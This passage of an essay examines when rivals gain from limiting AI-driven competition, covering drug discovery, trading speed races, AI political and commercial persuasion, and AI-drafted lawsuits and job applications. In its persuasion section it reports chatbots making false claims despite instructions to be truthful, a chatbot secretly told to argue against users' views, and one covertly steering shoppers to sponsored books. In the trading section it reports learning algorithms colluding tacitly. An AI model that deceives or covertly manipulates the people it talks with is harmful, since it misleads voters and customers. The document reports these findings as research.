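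One such rule gives credit to runners-up. Some journals now have a grace period in which they will still consider a paper after a competitor has published the same result. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, simulated a community of scientists who copy successful research habits. When the simulation rewarded being first, the scientists drifted towards smaller and less reliable studies, and credit for second place weakened this effect. But Hill and Stein note that the reward for being first also encourages hard work and early publication, and sharing credit weakens those incentives too. Credit for second place may also draw more teams into crowded projects, which would reduce rushing but increase duplication. Since scientists greatly overestimate the risk of being beaten, telling them the true odds might be an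 easier first step.

Data sharing reduces duplication more directly, but scientists resist sharing early because competitors can easily copy a structure once someone else has paid for the experiment. The Protein Data Bank settled on a compromise: scientists share their data only when they publish. Sharing failures would also help, since teams that don't know an approach has failed may spend money trying it again. The reward for sharing failures should probably be small, though, because large rewards for negative results pushed scientists towards smaller studies in the simulation by Tiokhin and colleagues.

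These rules are harder to apply to companies. A post on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, connected Hill and Stein's results to an old worry that inventors file too quickly and do less to refine their inventions because patent law rewards the first to file. A patent office can't easily give the runner-up a share of the patent. Companies could still share results from failed trials, which would spare patients from joining trials of drugs that another company already knows don't work.

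AI will probably change where the duplication happens. Anthropic's larger runs had a computing budget of $50,000 for 14 targets, or less than $4,000 per target, so little money is lost if several companies design binders for the same target. Much more will be wasted if they all then take similar drugs into human trials, so sharing results would save the most at that stage.

### Research that could also cause serious harm

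The case against limiting discovery assumes that outsiders gain from it. But some biological research could also help someone cause serious harm, and the same AI models can be useful for discovery and for misuse. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that this OpenAI model carried out protein-design work well and outscored every previously tested model on three of four question sets about biology relevant to misuse.

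A limit can make sense here because the results can be dangerous even if only one laboratory in the world is working on them. The case for a limit therefore doesn't depend on a race and has little to do with relative advantage. The laboratories may not want a limit, since most of the risk falls on other people, so someone else may have to impose one.

Such a limit can still be narrow. OpenAI says it can reserve the most sensitive biological capabilities of its GPT-5.6 models for trusted users while the public uses the rest. Withholding an entire general-purpose model would deprive its many harmless users too. But racing may add to the danger. Scientists who skip quality checks because they fear losing a race may skip safety checks for the same reason, so credit for runners-up could also make dangerous research a little safer.

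## Trading speed

Trading speed is close to a purely positional capability. A firm that reacts to a price five microseconds (millionths of a second) before its competitors gives other people almost nothing, whereas a laboratory that rushes its work on a protein at least gives other scientists the structure two months sooner. Economists have been able to measure trading speed unusually well because exchanges time-stamp orders to the microsecond.

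### How a stale quote becomes a profit

Traders compete on speed mostly for latency arbitrage, which means profiting from out-of-date prices. The same share often trades in many places. In 2021 the US had 16 stock exchanges and more than 50 other trading venues. Market makers post quotes on each of them, which are standing offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. They earn the difference, called the spread.

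In a hypothetical trade, market makers on exchanges A and B are both buying a share at $9.99 and selling it at $10.01.

1. A burst of buying on A lifts the price, and traders there now offer $10.05 for the share.
2. A market maker on B still has 1,000 shares on offer at $10.01. Her quote is stale.
3. She sends a message to cancel it. Four other firms have seen the same price change and send orders to buy.
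4. Exchange B deals with messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If one of the four firms gets there first, it buys the shares for $10,010 and sells them on A for $10,050, making $40 at the market maker's expense.

The profit in this example exists only because exchange B has to put one message first, even when five firms react to the same public price at the same moment. If all five are equally fast, the market maker loses the race four times out of five, so she can expect to lose $32 per price jump. If she makes 40 ordinary trades of 1,000 shares between jumps, she has to earn an extra 80 cents on each to break even. She does this by widening her spread, so investors who have never heard of the race end up paying for it.

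Suppose all five firms become a microsecond faster. Their odds stay the same and each has paid for the equipment, so the positional share is 1. Ordinary investors gain nothing from the extra microsecond, which is foreknowledge in Hirshleifer's sense, and they still pay the wider spread. Under the equal-increase test, speed is therefore a candidate for mutual restraint, and a limit that ended the race would help investors too.

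### What the race costs

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) follows one such trade from 2005 to 2011, between a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit per opportunity hardly changed. New competitors raised the speed a firm needed to collect the same profit, about $75 million a year for this one trade, but didn't drive the profit down as they would in most businesses.

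Measuring the whole race is harder because ordinary market data leaves out orders that arrive too late to change anything on the exchange. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses data obtained by the UK's financial regulator that includes these failed attempts. The data contains every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest UK companies over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion in total. The paper counts a race whenever at least two participants went after the same share at the same price at nearly the same time and some succeeded while others failed.

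Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winning message had reached the exchange slightly later than the losing one, but small random delays in the exchange's computers reversed the order. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares. The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money within a second.

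Six firms together won 82% of the races and also lost in 87% of them, because they entered so many. Of the quotes taken in races, they took about 80% but had posted only 42%. Much of the money therefore moved from slower market makers to these few fast firms.

Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the races cost investors 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value traded outside the races, or about £5.30 on a £100,000 trade. That is small for any one trade, but investors paid only a little over 3 basis points to trade, so ending the races would cut that cost by 17%. They estimated that the races were worth about £60 million a year in the UK and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

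The worldwide figure is less certain than the London one because it assumes that other markets work in roughly the same way. It also measures the money that firms compete for, not the waste. The $40 that a fast firm takes from a market maker goes from one firm to another and isn't lost. The waste is the resources spent on microwave links, undersea cables and rooftop sites next to exchanges, and the talent of engineers who could be doing something else.

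### What AI adds to trading

None of this takes much intelligence, because everyone in the race knows the right trade. A large language model would also be too slow, since it needs far longer than ten microseconds to produce a single word. AI matters more in slower trading, where a firm can profit by reading company news sooner, making better forecasts or learning a strategy through trial and error. These uses need separate tests, because earlier kinds of automation had different effects. Trading costs fell substantially as computers replaced people on trading floors, mostly before the mid-2000s, but the later race over microseconds did little for investors.

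Of the three, reading the news sooner is the closest to a pure speed advantage. If one firm's model can process a company's results in two seconds and everyone else needs two minutes, the firm mostly takes money from people who would soon have known the same thing.

Better forecasts can make prices more useful to some investors and less useful to others. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models a market in which every investor sees the same public records and also has a private clue, such as unexpectedly strong orders at a supplier. A more capable algorithm extracts more from the public records, so its owner relies less on the clue, and less of that private knowledge reaches the price. In one calculation, the precision with which prices revealed private news fell by about 16% after some investors upgraded and everyone retrained. But prices also came to reflect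 analysis that investors with weaker tools couldn't do. In a similar simulated market with trained neural networks, wider adoption made the price 12.4% more useful to a forecaster with limited tools and 6.8% less useful to one with advanced tools.

Real language models showed a small version of the first effect. Shimao gave GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol the same financial data on 50 company-quarters, then changed only a hypothetical private estimate of earnings. When the data included past market returns, the newer model's forecast moved about 6% less than the older model's.

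In the neural-network market, the benefit of upgrading to the stronger model fell by 44% as other investors adopted it. This doesn't mean the positional share is 0.44, because the formula needs the loss that a rival's upgrade causes, and some of the fall has a harmless explanation. Investors with weaker tools can learn from the price what others have already worked out, so they have less need to buy the stronger model. This learning also makes the contest partly self-limiting, but in the speed race a firm that falls behind can't pick up the winner's advantage by watching the price.

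Other simulations have had mixed results on whether AI traders make markets work better. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) placed Claude and Gemini models in a market with traders who bought and sold at random. As the models replaced the random traders, prices followed the asset's true value more closely. However, random traders are a low standard to beat, and the improvement depended on the models having accurate information. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), fourteen leading models traded with each other in a simulated auction market and reproduced well-known habits of human investors, with measurable effects on market stability. The models probably picked up these bad habits from the human writing they learn from.

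### When trading algorithms hold back

Restraint in a market can also be harmful. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes simulated traders that had private information and learned by reinforcement learning, a method in which an algorithm repeats whatever has earned rewards. The algorithms earned higher profits than competition would allow, although they never communicated and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

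This happened in two ways. In some markets, each algorithm traded cautiously but switched to aggressive trading if the price suggested that another had, so none gained by switching first. In others, the algorithms gave too much weight to unlucky losses and all abandoned aggressive strategies. Either way, they traded less on their information, so prices reflected less of it.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the financial writer Aaron Brown objected that collusion means a secret agreement, which these algorithms did not have. His objection to the word is reasonable, and the lack of an agreement may matter a great deal to a prosecutor, but other investors face the same less accurate prices whatever the behavior is called. A stronger objection is that the result depends on the set-up. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), a simulated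 market maker facing profit-seeking rivals adapted its quotes and took a dominant share of the market instead of colluding with them.

Restraint by the same firms can help or hurt investors. Investors lose nothing if firms stop spending money to trade microseconds faster, but they do lose if the firms stop competing on price or trading on what they know. An agreement that covered "AI trading" in general would combine both kinds of restraint.

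### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Budish and colleagues proposed to end the speed race by changing how exchanges match orders. In a frequent batch auction, every order that arrives within the same short interval, such as a tenth of a second, counts as simultaneous. At the end of the interval, the exchange matches all the orders at a single price.

In the earlier example, the market maker on B would have the rest of the interval to cancel her offer at $10.01. If she didn't, the four firms would have to outbid each other for her shares, which would push the price towards $10.05 and leave little of the $40 for any of them. A 5-microsecond lead would help a firm only if the news came in the last 5 microseconds of the interval. A tenth of a second contains 100,000 microseconds, so that would happen about once in 20,000 times.

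This removes the usual difficulty with mutual restraint, which is that rivals have to trust each other. No firm has to check what its competitors have installed or promise to stop buying faster equipment. The exchange uses its clock to apply the limit to everyone who trades there, and a firm gains almost nothing by paying for a faster connection.

A speed bump is a smaller change, in which the exchange delays incoming orders before processing them. IEX, a US exchange, delays all of them by 350 microseconds. An equal delay doesn't change who arrives first, so it helps only because IEX can update orders whose prices automatically follow the wider market while the incoming orders wait. A market maker who sets her own price on IEX doesn't get this protection, because her cancellation is delayed too.

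The main objection to batching is that it delays price discovery, the process by which new information reaches prices. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, points out that no trade can set a price between auctions, so news that arrives just after one auction waits for the next. When news comes at unpredictable times, this is a reason to hold auctions very frequently. But with ten auctions a second, the average wait is a twentieth of a second, and it is hard to think of an investment decision that depends on so short a delay. The objection is much stronger against auctions several seconds apart.

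### What happened in Taiwan

The best evidence comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which switched from batch auctions to continuous trading in March 2020. Until then, it matched orders about every five seconds and was the only large stock market that relied mainly on such auctions. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares the exchange's 100 largest stocks with similar ones in South Korea, partly because the switch came just as the COVID-19 pandemic was hitting markets.

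They found that market makers lost more to better-informed or faster traders after the switch, as Budish and colleagues' theory predicts. Other costs of market making fell, but not by enough to offset these losses, so investors paid more to trade overall. The increase came from the most heavily traded stocks. In the less traded ones, the two effects cancelled out. Some measures of how well prices reflected information improved, and others got worse.

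Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reported nearly the opposite. It found that the number of shares on offer at the quoted prices more than doubled and spreads narrowed. Citadel Securities is a large market maker that profits from continuous trading, so its analysis deserves some suspicion. But Budish also has an interest, as a leading advocate of batch auctions and a co-author of the London study.

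Aldridge also describes a 2026 paper by Lee, Riccò and Wang, which found that the switch improved trading conditions and price accuracy for small and medium-sized companies but made little difference to price accuracy for large ones. Faster traders got more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. These findings conflict less than they seem to with those of Indriawan and colleagues, whose sample included only large companies. Continuous trading may help rarely traded stocks but make popular ones more expensive to trade.

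These results are weak evidence about auctions held every tenth of a second, because Taiwan's were about fifty times slower. Studies of spreads also leave out what firms spend on speed, where a limit would bring the main saving. Taiwan still batches some trades. In May 2026 the Taipei Times reported that the exchange matched odd lots (trades smaller than one standard unit of shares) every five seconds and was considering a shorter cycle.

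### Why exchanges keep the race

Few exchanges have offered batch auctions, and no major stock exchange now relies on them for most of its trading, even though they could save investors money and so might win customers. One reason is that exchanges profit from the speed race. They sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own. According to a16z crypto's summary of a talk by Budish, modern stock exchanges make their money from data and speed, not from trading fees. Indriawan and colleagues add that trading volume rose after Taiwan's switch to continuous trading, which gives exchanges that charge by volume another reason to prefer it. The exchanges would therefore lose money by imposing the limit, and they are the ones who would have to impose it.

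Exchanges that hold auctions usually run them alongside a continuous market, which makes the results hard to interpret. According to Aldridge, the European Union's markets regulator found in 2019 that 99.9% of orders in European periodic auctions took their prices from elsewhere. Such auctions can protect the people who use them, but they depend on the continuous market for prices. Fast firms also have good reason to keep their microwave links as long as other venues reward speed.

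A regulator could deal with both problems by applying one rule to every venue under its authority. The finance scholar Ravi Jagannathan has called for carefully designed market experiments to find out why batch auctions haven't caught on. One useful experiment would randomly select some heavily traded and some rarely traded stocks and have every venue trade them in auctions a tenth of a second apart. If the regulator also required firms to report their spending on speed, it could measure the waste directly instead of inferring it from the profits at stake.

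## Persuasion of voters and customers

Only one campaign can win an election, so skill at persuasion seems to give a campaign a relative advantage, much as a faster connection does for a trader. But persuasion also affects voters, who can come away from a conversation knowing more or believing something false, whereas trading a microsecond faster does nothing for investors. Any case for limiting AI persuasion therefore depends on whether AI persuades people at all, whether rival efforts cancel out, and how those efforts affect their audience.

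### How well AI persuades

AI can persuade people in conversations they agree to have. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Afterwards, people's agreement with the position was typically 9.4 points higher on a 100-point scale than in a comparison group. For one model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points.

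The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Instructions to use facts and evidence worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. About 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when told to use information and 78% under other instructions.

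*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) tested persuasion about candidates. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports the main results in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. More than 2,000 Americans talked with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements. In Canada and Poland the shift was about 10 points. The effects were weaker after a month but still present, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

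These chatbots made false claims even when Lin and colleagues told them to be truthful, and those supporting right-leaning candidates made more. The same tool can therefore mislead one side's audience more than the other's. The participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

AI now persuades better than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for weeks and could win cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more. In a separate test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting donations for Save the Children.

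A shift in opinion doesn't translate directly into votes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations also led people to sign petitions, but the instructions that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures.

### Reaching voters and shoppers

In all these experiments, the conversation was certain to happen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion without that certainty in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.

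After five weeks, only a third of this group had seen any mention of the policy. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but 40% still never saw a mention. The secret campaign moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. At the end of the experiment, a single open conversation moved support by 21 points among people who had used an ordinary chatbot.

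Getting voters' attention is the expensive part of AI persuasion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is too small to transform an election.

Campaigns are already trying to persuade voters with AI. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia in 2026, told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI", but his team used chatbots to text voters. He called the texts another way to make people feel listened to. Such chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about. Recording voters' concerns has absolute value if candidates act on what they learn. Candidates also compete to influence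 the chatbots that voters already use. An official at Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that has built software for this purpose, told Marketplace (*Candidates campaign for AI attention*, 2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over those chatbots' answers about them.

Shoppers are easier to reach because they start the conversation themselves. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book to receive and secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Among people using a search engine that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about the rate expected by chance. Among those using a chatbot instructed to promote sponsored books, 61.2% did.

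Salvi and colleagues picked the sponsored books at random, so on average they were no better than the others. The chatbot also didn't make people significantly more likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. It mostly moved sales from one book to another, like the business stealing described earlier for drugs. If every publisher paid for the same promotion, the chatbot could no longer favour one book over another, and each publisher would sell about as many books as before. The chatbot's owner would keep the fees, much as stock exchanges profit from the race for speed.

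### When both sides use it

Suppose candidate A is losing an election to candidate B by 49% to 51%. Each campaign then uses AI to win 3% of all voters away from the other.

| | A wins over | B wins over | Result (A–B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither uses AI** | 0 | 0 | 49–51 |
| **Only A uses AI** | 3% | 0 | 52–48 |
| **Both use it equally** | 3% | 3% | 49–51 |
| **A reaches more voters** | 3% | 1% | 51–49 |

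At $60 per persuaded voter, the two campaigns in the third row spend $3.6 million between them and finish where they started, so the positional share is 1. Neither can safely stop alone, because B would lose the election if it did, and A would fall further behind.

Unequal access changes the winner, as the last row shows. This inequality may come less from the AI itself than from money for reaching voters, lists of phone numbers and control of a popular chatbot, which are harder to copy. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small open model, of a kind anyone can download, to pick its most persuasive replies, and it did at least as well as the much larger GPT-4o version released in August 2024. A limit on AI could also make the contest less equal if it mostly held back a poorer campaign that couldn't afford human canvassers.

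The messages matter too, even if the margin stays the same. Suppose that instead of winning converts, each campaign persuades 3% of voters, all supporters of the other side, to stay at home. B still wins by 2% of the electorate, but 60,000 fewer people vote. Or suppose each campaign wins its 30,000 converts with a false story about the other candidate. The result is again unchanged, but 60,000 people now believe something untrue. If the stories were true and relevant, those 60,000 people would have learned something useful.

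Experiments on AI debate offer some evidence about how hearing both sides affects people's judgment. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of the same model argued for opposite answers to science and technology questions. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but it didn't improve when a single AI argued for one answer, right or wrong.

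*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single AI adviser lowered it slightly. People abandoned a correct answer about half the time when a single adviser argued against it.

So two equally skilled persuaders don't exactly cancel out. In these debates, the side with the correct answer gained ground, as should happen in an election campaign. But everyone in the debates heard both sides and could compare them. A voter who gets texts from only one campaign is like the person with the lone adviser. If the two campaigns text different voters, their effects can cancel in the vote count but leave both groups worse informed.

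Elections also involve questions of value, which have no correct answer for a debate to reveal. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models leaders who can pay to change public opinion and need a majority to act. A leader with no rival prefers an almost evenly split public, because a small push can then produce a majority for whatever policy the leader wants next. When two opposed leaders alternate in power, each also has a reason to build a larger majority that would be expensive for the other to reverse. Cheaper persuasion can therefore either increase or reduce polarization. Either way, the leaders are choosing what people will think, so an even contest between them may still be bad for the public.

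### Limiting the method instead of the strength

Persuasion can help voters and customers, who are outsiders in these contests. If a chatbot persuades someone to quit smoking, that person is healthier whatever happens to the company that runs it. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested AI conversations with people who believed a conspiracy theory. Among those who leaned towards believing it, 16.5% leaned against it afterwards. When the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, the figure was only 5.7%.

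A cap on persuasive strength would limit these conversations along with the harmful ones. Hackenburg and colleagues tested one such cap by holding a chatbot's messages to the length and speed of a human debater's, and the chatbot lost its advantage over coached debaters. This would make contests between people and AI fairer, but it works by giving the audience less information, true as well as false.

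A ban on deception is more precise, and it may not make campaigns much less persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up evidence. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive. If that holds generally, an honest campaign is at little disadvantage against a dishonest rival, so a promise of honesty is easier to keep than a promise to persuade less. But the test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A real campaign might also save money by not checking what its chatbot says, and a well-chosen lie about a candidate could do more damage than a false statistic about housing policy.

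Honesty rules also miss a lot, because accurate claims can still mislead by leaving things out, as David Rand, who co-wrote the *Science* and *Nature* papers, pointed out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The debates suggest that making sure people hear the other side would be a partial remedy.

Another approach is to tell people what the chatbot is for. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, found that disclosing an intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive. But in the bookshop experiment, a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the share of people choosing promoted books from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. A warning also made no clear difference in *Just the Facts*, although in that case a weaker persuasive effect would have been undesirable.

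Campaigns can also use warnings against their rivals. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot arguing for the consensus among economists persuaded fewer people when they thought it was politically biased. A campaign that is losing an argument could therefore accuse its rival's chatbot of bias, fairly or not. A standard notice on every campaign chatbot would be harder to abuse.

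### The ban on broadcast cigarette advertising

Competing advertisers have accepted a limit before. Cigarette companies spent heavily on television partly to take smokers from each other, and any company that stopped alone risked losing customers to the rest. In 1969 they offered to jointly stop advertising on television and radio if Congress would protect them from antitrust law. Congress instead banned the commercials from 2 January 1971.

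The ban saved the companies money at first. According to the Federal Trade Commission, their spending on advertising and promotion fell from $361 million in 1970 to $252 million in 1971. But the companies shifted their spending to magazines, billboards and promotions, and by 1975 they were spending $491 million, which was about as much as before the ban when adjusted for inflation. Economists who later studied the industry generally found that the ban had helped its profits. One likely reason is that new brands could no longer become known through television.

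Smokers did less well after the ban on cigarette commercials. From 1967, broadcasters that ran the commercials also had to give airtime to antismoking messages, and smoking per adult fell while those messages were on the air. Once the commercials stopped, the obligation lapsed and most of the messages disappeared. Smoking per adult then rose slightly, from about 4,000 cigarettes a year in 1970 to about 4,150 in 1973. Other things changed in those years, so the ban may not have caused the rise, but it didn't produce the quick fall its supporters wanted.

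The ban restricted one channel, so it removed useful persuasion along with the harmful kind and left the companies free to compete through other channels. A ban on AI text messages from campaigns could fail in the same way. Campaigns would spend the money on other advertising, and voters would lose a way to ask a candidate questions at any hour.

### Pledges on AI in campaigns

Recent pledges have mostly targeted the method of persuasion. In February 2024, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They promised to work on detecting and labelling realistic fake audio, video and images of candidates, and false information about how to vote. The accord had no penalties. The Brennan Center for Justice, a US policy institute, later reviewed the companies' progress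 and found their reporting too uneven to show how well they had kept their promises. The accord also didn't cover the kind of persuasion tested in the experiments above, because a chatbot that argues for a candidate in text doesn't fake anyone's face or voice.

European political parties signed a code of conduct in April 2024, before the European Parliament elections. They promised not to spread deceptive AI content and to label any content they made with AI. But national parties ran most of the campaigning. The research group AI Forensics found 51 uses of AI-made images by French parties in that year's European and national campaigns, none of them labelled. Parties expect to face each other again, which gives them some reason to keep a promise, but only if someone notices when they break it.

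The next pledge would be more useful if it covered campaign chatbots. The text-message systems in the CBS report work from campaign-approved material, so each campaign already has a file of what its chatbot may say. If rivals agreed to publish those files, journalists and opponents could check the claims, and voters could read both sides.

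## Lawsuits, job applications and public comments

Voters can delete a campaign's text message, but a judge has to deal with whatever the parties file. Employers and government agencies also have to sort through the documents they request. AI makes these documents easier for everyone to produce. In court, each side may put in more effort because the other does, and neither gains. When an employer uses a letter to judge the person who wrote it, the employer learns less from it once anyone can produce a good one. Shorter documents would reduce the extra effort in court, but they wouldn't make the letters informative again.

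### Lawyers on both sides

The clearest measurements of matched effort predate AI. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) studied 814 pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their police and fire unions from 1978 to 1995. Each side proposed a pay rise, and an arbitrator (a private judge) had to pick one of the two proposals. The table shows how often the employer won.

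| | Union had no lawyer | Union had a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer had no lawyer** | 41% | 19% |
| **Employer had a lawyer** | 71% | 45% |

An employer's chance of winning in arbitration was about the same when both sides had lawyers as when neither did, though it changed a lot when only one side had one. After adjusting for the size of the proposals, Ashenfelter and colleagues estimated that an employer's lawyer lowered the pay rise arbitrators favoured by 2.48 percentage points, and a union's lawyer raised it by 2.12. That gives a positional share of 0.85 for employers and 1.17 for unions. A lawyer cost a union about $5,000 and an employer up to $15,000, which was worthwhile for either side even in a dispute over the pay of only 5 to 10 employees.

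Both sides seem to have learned this. They both had lawyers in 30% of cases in 1978, and in 67% between 1990 and 1995. At first, the employers' lawyers were useful because they narrowed the gap between the two proposals by more than half a percentage point, but this effect disappeared after 1983. The study wasn't an experiment, so the sides with lawyers may have had stronger cases.

Some unions and employers have agreed to stop trying to outdo each other in certain disputes. Their contracts send these grievances to "expedited arbitration", which usually bars lawyers and sets no precedent for later cases. They can do this because they expect more disputes and can write the rule before one begins, whereas two drivers who crash into each other had no chance to agree on one beforehand.

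### More lawsuits, and more paper in each

AI has made legal drafting easier for lawyers and for people without one. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, counted US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For about two decades, someone appeared without a lawyer ("pro se") in roughly 11% of them. The share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where drafting the complaint is much of the work, and there was almost none in patent cases.

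Each case also generates more docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded events). In the first six months, the number rose by 38% in cases where someone had no lawyer and by 23% in the rest. Shah and Levy warn of an arms race between litigants. Their figures are consistent with one, but they would look much the same if everyone found drafting easier and nobody was responding to an opponent. Cases don't take longer to finish, so judges and court staff have so far kept up with the extra work.

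Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* disputes how much of the increase AI caused. It notes that filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that growing household debt and weaker federal enforcement also push people into court. It also questions the software that Shah and Levy used to detect AI text, which flagged 18% of complaints in early 2026.

Those doubts are reasonable. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers then calibrated their method on filings that cited invented cases, a sure sign of AI, and found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. So AI drafting is common, but its effect on the number of lawsuits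 is less certain.

Opponents have to pay to answer these suits. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites a law firm's finding that employment suits by people without lawyers rose 49% in 2025. Lawyers also add to the volume of filings. *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three Florida judges rebuked a family lawyer for using AI to generate "frivolous, scattershot arguments".

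### What a cover letter used to show

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com between 2021 and mid-2024. Each applicant named a price and wrote a short proposal. Galdin and Silbert had an AI model score the proposals on nine questions, such as whether the writer had read the job post and understood the task.

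Before ChatGPT, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved the writer's chances of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $26. Employers had no use for the proposal itself, but tailoring one took time, and workers who spent that time were more likely to complete the job successfully. Economists call such a proposal a signal, and it works only if good workers find it easier to send than bad workers do.

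By spring 2024 the same improvement was worth only about $15. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, workers had spent less time on the better-tailored ones, and a good proposal no longer predicted that the worker would do the job well. The average job drew 63 applications, up from 29, and employers seriously considered about 17 of them.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and then removed the written proposals. In the model without proposals, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Ratings and work history were poor substitutes for the proposals because they explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. More able workers also tended to need higher pay, so they did badly once employers chose mainly on price.

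Average wages in the model fell by 5%, but the total loss to workers and employers was only 1%, partly because workers no longer spent time writing proposals. The harm was mostly to good workers who lost jobs to worse ones. Proposals carry no information in the model, but employers in 2024 still gave them some weight, so the real effect that year was probably smaller.

Rivals who get the same tool don't benefit equally when the tool replaces the skill that the contest was measuring. Suppose Ana is a better worker than Ben and used to write a better application letter. If AI writes an excellent letter for each of them, Ana loses her advantage, Ben gains, and the employer is more likely to hire the wrong person. By contrast, their chances stay the same when they both buy tailored suits for the interview.

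### Two gloomy predictions

Public comments can suffer from both problems. US agencies invite comments on the rules they propose, and a detailed comment used to suggest that its author knew or cared about the subject. In 2017 broadband companies organised millions of fraudulent comments against internet regulation, and a 19-year-old student submitted millions in favour of it.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe the same pattern in *Is AI Good for Democracy?* (Schneier on Security, February 2026). They cite an estimate that by 2025 people were using AI to help write a fifth of public submissions to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. Agencies then need AI to read them all. Schneier and Sanders call such arms races "inevitable" because everyone in an adversarial system has a reason to use AI and, without new regulation, is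 free to do so. They add that AI companies profit no matter who is ahead. Freelancer.com profits in a similar way, on a small scale, by including its writing tool in paid memberships.

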